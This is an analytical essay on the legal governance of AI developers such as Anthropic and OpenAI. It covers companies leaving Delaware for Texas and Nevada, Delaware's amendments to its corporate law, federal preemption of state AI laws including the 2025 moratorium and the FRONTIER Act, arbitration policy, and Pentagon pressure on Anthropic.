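Far more companies stay in Delaware than leave. LexBlog's 2026 list, which runs to early July, includes 43 moves, 32 of them out of Delaware. Sixteen of those 32 companies chose Texas, including Archer, whose stockholders did not approve the move. Thirteen chose Nevada, two chose the Cayman Islands and one chose Maryland. Five companies moved to Delaware. The computer maker Dell left for Texas, as did four affiliated energy businesses worth a combined $89 billion, none of which was a corporation. ExxonMobil also moved to Texas, but from New Jersey.

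The pace of moves to Nevada and Texas has increased. Anderson counts 29 announced by early July, compared to 36 in all of 2025. But Delaware started with a large lead. *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*, by ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found that 2,686 of the 4,297 companies it covered were incorporated in Delaware, 229 in Nevada and 48 in Texas.

Delaware seems to have recovered some ground among new listings. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) covers companies worth more than $250 million shortly after listing. Delaware's share of these fell to 77 percent in 2025, then rose to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. *DExit* (2026) reports a count that also included smaller companies, in which Delaware's 2025 share was just under 62 percent and Nevada's was nearly 17 percent. Nevada seems to appeal especially to small companies, partly because it is cheap. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals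 told its stockholders that moving there would replace about $200,000 a year in Delaware franchise fees with $650.

The companies that leave Delaware have something in common with AI developers. Foley & Lardner found that most public companies proposing to move between January 2024 and March 2026 were founder-led or controlled technology businesses. Other companies find it harder to win the shareholder vote. Lawyers at Cooley note in *Choosing Your Corporate Home* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that proxy advisers and large institutional investors have often opposed moves to Nevada and Texas. Their opposition would matter little at Anthropic, where the founders have a majority.

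### Does competition between states improve the law?

Companies that leave Delaware usually complain that its judges have become hard to predict, a view the Tesla case did much to spread. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick cancelled Musk's pay package, worth about $56 billion. *Is "DExit" real?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that stockholders then approved it again by a large majority, but she refused to restore it and awarded the plaintiff's lawyers $345 million. The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the package in December 2025.

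Mayer Brown's *Reincorporation Considerations* (2026) describes two companies that left Delaware and explained why. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved its main business to Nevada and urged others to consider leaving. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved to Texas, and its chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, wrote that the Court of Chancery had been "rife with unpredictable outcomes". On this view, stockholders pay for weak lawsuits through legal fees and settlements, and competition forces Delaware to fix the problem.

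Critics reply that managers choose where to incorporate, so states compete to please managers. The law professor William Cary made this argument in 1974, when he accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter, another law professor, answered in 1977 that investors would pay less for stock in a company with bad governance, which gives managers a reason to choose good law. Both arguments still have some force, because founders have to care what investors think when they need to raise money but can largely ignore them if they already have a majority of the votes and plenty of cash.

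Winter's answer is weaker when applied to AI safety, even if investors price governance perfectly. Investors will pay less for a company whose directors might cheat them, but much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no stock in the company. Competition among states could therefore produce the law that stockholders want and still leave the public with too little protection.

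However, many of the lawsuits that drove companies out of Delaware concerned founders' pay and mergers, which have little to do with safety. Texas could have made only those suits harder to bring, but its 3 percent threshold applies to all derivative suits, including an oversight claim that a board ignored repeated warnings about a model.

### When Delaware changes its own law to keep companies

The public can see a listed company's move to another state in advance, because the board has to propose it and stockholders have to vote on it. At Anthropic or OpenAI, the mission guardian can also resist. None of these protections applies when Delaware's legislature changes the law for companies that stay. Every Delaware charter is subject to later amendments of the DGCL, so neither the trust nor the Foundation could veto an amendment.

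Husch Blackwell's *DEXIT* says that Meta was reportedly considering a move to Texas, and within weeks of the first reports, in early 2025, Delaware legislators introduced Senate Bill 21. Anthropic and OpenAI did not have to move or ask for anything to benefit from the bill's safe harbors and limits on inspection.

Delaware has a strong financial reason to keep companies happy. Fox reports that franchise taxes and similar fees from businesses registered there provided 26.6 percent of the state's net revenue in the year to June 2026. He cites law professor Roberta Romano's 1985 argument that dependence on this money reassures companies that Delaware will not suddenly change its law to their disadvantage. Texas earns too little from incorporations to offer the same assurance. But this dependence also makes it hard for Delaware to refuse large companies' demands when they threaten to leave, and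 it gives the state no similar reason to protect people harmed by an AI system, who pay no franchise tax.

Delaware is probably more likely to weaken its law further than Anthropic or OpenAI is to reincorporate elsewhere. Fox expects the Texas election to strengthen Delaware's position, which would reduce the pressure on its legislators. A few unpopular court decisions could revive that pressure. Delaware might then copy the Texas threshold for derivative suits, which would prevent a stockholder with one share from bringing an oversight claim against an AI company's board.

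AI companies can partly protect themselves by writing safeguards into their charters instead of relying on the statute. For example, Anthropic could promise in its charter to give the trust the full results of its safety tests, and that promise would survive a later cut to stockholders' inspection rights unless the legislature expressly overrode it. But a charter cannot easily replace the right to sue, because the legislature can change which claims a court will hear and what a plaintiff must prove.

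## Could federal law override these arrangements?

Congress could override almost all the state law that governs Anthropic and OpenAI, because valid federal law prevails over state law. But the main bills of 2025 and 2026 targeted state rules about AI systems and would have left Delaware's corporate law largely unaffected. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general are more exposed to such bills, because state officials enforce them and they deal directly with the safety of AI models.

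### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, takes three forms. In express preemption, a federal statute explicitly bars states from making certain kinds of rules. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject, such as nuclear reactor safety, is so thorough that courts infer Congress left no room for state rules. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when a state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

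Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI models, so a court would have little basis for finding field preemption today. The political argument is mostly about express preemption, whose effect depends on the words Congress chooses. A president cannot preempt state law simply by announcing a policy, because preemption must rest on the Constitution, a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes.

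### Why corporate law has stayed with the states

Nothing in the Constitution reserves corporate law to the states. Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to enact a national corporation statute, but it has mostly left the subject to the states. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to read federal statutes as displacing state corporate law unless Congress clearly intended them to.

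In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), a company that owned 95 percent of Kirby Lumber used a Delaware merger procedure to buy out the other stockholders for $150 a share. They thought their shares were worth at least $772 and sued under the federal rule against securities fraud. The Supreme Court held that the rule covers deception and manipulation, not a fully disclosed deal that is merely unfair. For the same reason, a stockholder in an AI company has no federal securities fraud claim over a bad balancing decision if the company told the truth about it.

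In *CTS v. Dynamics* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana law that took away the votes of anyone who acquired a large block of a company's stock, unless the other stockholders restored them. Dynamics, which wanted to raise its stake in CTS from 9.6 to 27.5 percent, argued that federal takeover law preempted the Indiana law and that the Indiana law interfered with interstate commerce. The Court rejected both arguments and stressed that states have long defined stockholders' voting rights. Its reasoning helps protect the special shares at Anthropic and OpenAI, which also distribute votes under state law.

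Congress has made exceptions, mostly for listed companies. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 regulates what they disclose and how they ask stockholders for votes. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required independent audit committees and banned most company loans to executives. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added advisory votes on executive pay.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, cannot extend them as it likes. In the 1980s it issued a rule to stop listed companies from reducing existing stockholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1990 because Congress had not given the SEC power over how companies distribute votes. The SEC would therefore probably need a new statute to abolish a founders' share like Anthropic's.

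### The attempts to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The provision covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems, but exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general opposed it, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*, and Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

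Supporters then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that this failed too, after the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called it "controversial". This fits the pattern that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in the history of technology law. Congress usually preempts state law only when it puts a federal rule in its place, which the moratorium did not do, and the major preemption laws have typically had bipartisan support.

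President Trump responded on December 11, 2025, with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband funding to states that have them. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

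The order does not invalidate any state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law already violates the Constitution or existing federal law, and lawyers at Latham & Watkins expected the effort to face legal hurdles (Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*). One argument the order suggests is that state AI laws improperly regulate interstate commerce, but *CTS* would be an obstacle to using that argument against a corporate statute.

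The order also called for draft legislation to preempt state AI laws that conflict with its policy. The draft had to exempt laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. Corporate law and charity law are not among the exemptions, but they probably did not need one, since neither is an AI law in the ordinary sense.

The 2026 bills would have set federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group thought the draft did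 too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft followed a new frontier safety bill in Illinois. California already had such a law, so the Illinois bill gave developers more reason to want a single national rule.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the frontier provisions, with two more sponsors from each party. The House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. The sponsors' announcement, published by Capitol Releases, lists independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports among the bill's requirements. In another release published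 there, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption".

Senate negotiators drafted a more interventionist plan in September. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, responded in October to a separate framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. Londono argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it preempted state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

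### What counts as an AI law?

Subchapter XV of the DGCL, which contains the PBC rules, applies in the same way to Anthropic and to a company that sells glasses. It does not target the development of AI models, so the June draft's wording would not cover it. The 2025 moratorium would probably not have applied to the subchapter either, because the subchapter is a general law.

A broadly worded federal law could override these arrangements. A 1978 statute prevents states from enforcing laws "related to" airlines' prices, routes or services. In 1992, the Supreme Court held that this statute barred state attorneys general from using ordinary consumer protection law against misleading airfare advertisements. If Congress preempted every state law "related to" AI development, a company could argue that a Delaware judge cannot delay a model's release, even in a suit about directors' duties.

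Anthropic's trust would probably survive even if federal law overrode state regulation of AI companies. In a 1995 case about frequent-flyer miles, the Supreme Court let passengers sue an airline for breaking its own contract, because the state was only enforcing a promise the airline had chosen to make. Anthropic likewise chose to create the trust and give it voting stock, neither of which Delaware required.

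OpenAI's conditions are harder to classify. The company and its nonprofit signed the California memorandum, which makes it look like a contract. But they signed while the attorneys general had the power to oppose the restructuring, and several terms govern how OpenAI must make decisions on AI safety. OpenAI could call the memorandum AI regulation in the form of a contract. The attorneys general could answer that they were enforcing charity law, which applies equally to hospitals and museums.

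Whether a federal law would override these arrangements would depend on its wording. A ban on enforcing any "law or regulation" about AI might not cover a memorandum, but one that also mentioned orders, agreements and "other requirements" probably would. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence preserving state charity law and agreements made under it.

If the attorneys general lost their power to enforce the conditions, the mission-only clause would remain in the PBC's charter, and the safety committee would keep its contract. The Foundation could still enforce both, but its board overlaps with the PBC's, so OpenAI would lose the only enforcers clearly independent of it.

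Stockholder suits in the Court of Chancery would survive a ban on state AI regulation, but some would become weaker. Directors who knowingly break a safety law are among the easiest to sue. If Congress suspended California's SB 53 and put nothing in its place, directors who ignored its reporting rules would have a strong argument that they had broken no enforceable law. Preemption under a bill like the FRONTIER Act could instead make Delaware suits easier to win, because stockholders could rely on the federal requirements. If a critical audit went to the board before it voted on a release, stockholders could probably inspect the audit under section 220.

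### A federal corporate law for AI developers

Congress could also regulate the companies' structure directly. The best-known modern proposal is Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018, which never became law. It would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to get a federal charter. Their directors would have had to consider workers, customers and communities as well as stockholders, and employees would have elected at least 40 percent of the board.

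That last rule would give Anthropic's employees three of the seven board seats. The trust now votes on four seats and the other stockholders on three, so one or both would have to give up seats. The trust's power to elect directors would depend on whether Congress let special classes of stock fill the remaining seats.

A company with a federal charter could still follow Delaware corporate law. National banks have federal charters, but their regulator lets them adopt Delaware's corporate governance rules where these do not conflict with banking law. Congress could create a similar arrangement for AI developers and add a few safety requirements.

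Licensing would be less disruptive. A developer would remain a Delaware PBC but would need federal permission to train or release certain models. The agency could forbid a release that section 365 allows, but a cautious board could still choose to wait. Changes of control might also need the agency's approval, as they do at banks. This could protect a mission guardian or give federal officials influence over who replaces it.

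In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with some of these features. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI systems can help build their successors. In *AI*, the commentator Parekh (2026) thinks the proposal comes close to "a license to train", because a government agency could stop a training run even if there were no imminent danger.

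A third possibility is a federal duty for directors, for which banking again provides a precedent. Since 1989, federal law has let regulators recover damages from directors of failed insured banks for gross negligence. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that this standard is a minimum and that states may be stricter. A similar law for AI developers would override the charter clauses that protect careless directors in Delaware, and would make an even bigger difference in Nevada. It would also make a public agency responsible for suing, and the agency would not need to own stock or expect a share of the damages. The "duty of care" in the Senate draft would fall on the companies, not on their directors personally.

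A federal duty could also settle whether OpenAI's mission-only clause is valid. If Congress required directors to put safety ahead of profit, that duty would override section 365(a) wherever the two conflicted. If it instead required them always to consider stockholders' returns, the clause would be invalid.

### Arbitration and securities policy

The SEC could affect stockholders' rights without any new statute. On September 17, 2025, it announced that it would no longer delay a company's share offering on the ground that the charter or bylaws require investors to arbitrate federal securities claims. In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge, the proceedings are usually confidential, and the company can often prevent investors from bringing claims as a group. An investor misled about an AI company's safety tests might have to bring a small claim alone.

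Delaware had already amended section 115 of the DGCL. Since August 1, 2025, the section has let a company choose where stockholders bring such claims only if the stockholders can still use at least one court in Delaware. Lawyers generally read this as ruling out compulsory arbitration. Suits about directors' duties have had similar protection since 2015.

The SEC's policy does not override section 115, because it only determines how the agency treats companies that want to sell shares. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 is a greater threat to section 115 because it requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly used it to strike down state rules that single out arbitration. An AI company could argue that its charter is an arbitration agreement and that section 115 is such a rule. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a charter or bylaw counts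 as an arbitration agreement under the Act.

If the company won, disputes about balancing could move out of the Court of Chancery and out of public view. Other boards would then learn little from them, a serious loss because Delaware has only one decision applying section 365.

| | Ban on state AI regulation | Federal corporate law for AI developers | Securities policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subchapter XV | Survives, because it applies to every kind of business. Very broad wording could limit its use against AI releases. | A federal charter could replace it. Licensing would leave it in place but narrow the board's choices. | Survives. The SEC regulates disclosure and not the purposes directors must serve. |
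| Anthropic's trust | Almost certainly survives, because Anthropic created it voluntarily. | Depends on who may elect directors under the new law. | Survives. The SEC has no general power to redistribute votes. |
| Attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI | Depends on whether the ban covers agreements with state officials and whether it spares charity law. | Supervision of the Foundation probably survives. A federal duty could confirm or cancel the mission-only clause. | Survive, because they do not depend on securities law. |
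| Stockholder suits in Chancery | Survive, but lose state AI laws as a basis for claims unless federal rules replace them. | Depends on whether Congress adds to state duties or sends all such cases to federal court. | Survive under section 115, unless the Federal Arbitration Act overrides it. |

### The position in December 2026

No preemption bill had passed by early December. Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) writes that AI legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump's lead in resisting regulation. The administration has accepted some voluntary oversight. Amodei notes that the administration's agreement with AI companies, the Accord on Super Intelligence, supports placing outside evaluators inside those companies.

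Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Institute for Law & AI calculated before the election that Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will now find it easier to block a preemption bill, but they will probably need Republican votes to pass one of their own, and Trump can veto it. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise, which is even more likely to be true after the election. Agreement still looked distant on December 2, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported competing views from a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate.

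According to Parekh, Amodei's November outline proposes a federal law that would mainly set minimum standards, which states could exceed in most areas, and would not shield compliant companies from liability. Such a law would probably leave OpenAI's state conditions in place.

Anthropic's earlier lobbying was less favorable to state regulation. In June it asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. It would have preempted some state AI laws (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing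 or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible but agreed to revise the draft. Amodei's essay is therefore good evidence of the company's current public position, but the exceptions allowed by "mainly" and "most areas" will matter when someone writes the bill.

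OpenAI has said less about who should make the rules. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they gave the government no role in enforcing those limits, so it is hard to tell from their essay what OpenAI wants from state law.

### Pressure without preemption

The federal government can also use its power as a customer to push a company away from its mission. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Delaware law had not changed, and Anthropic's board was still free to refuse, but the designation made refusing much more expensive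 by threatening the company's business with other military contractors as well as with the Pentagon.
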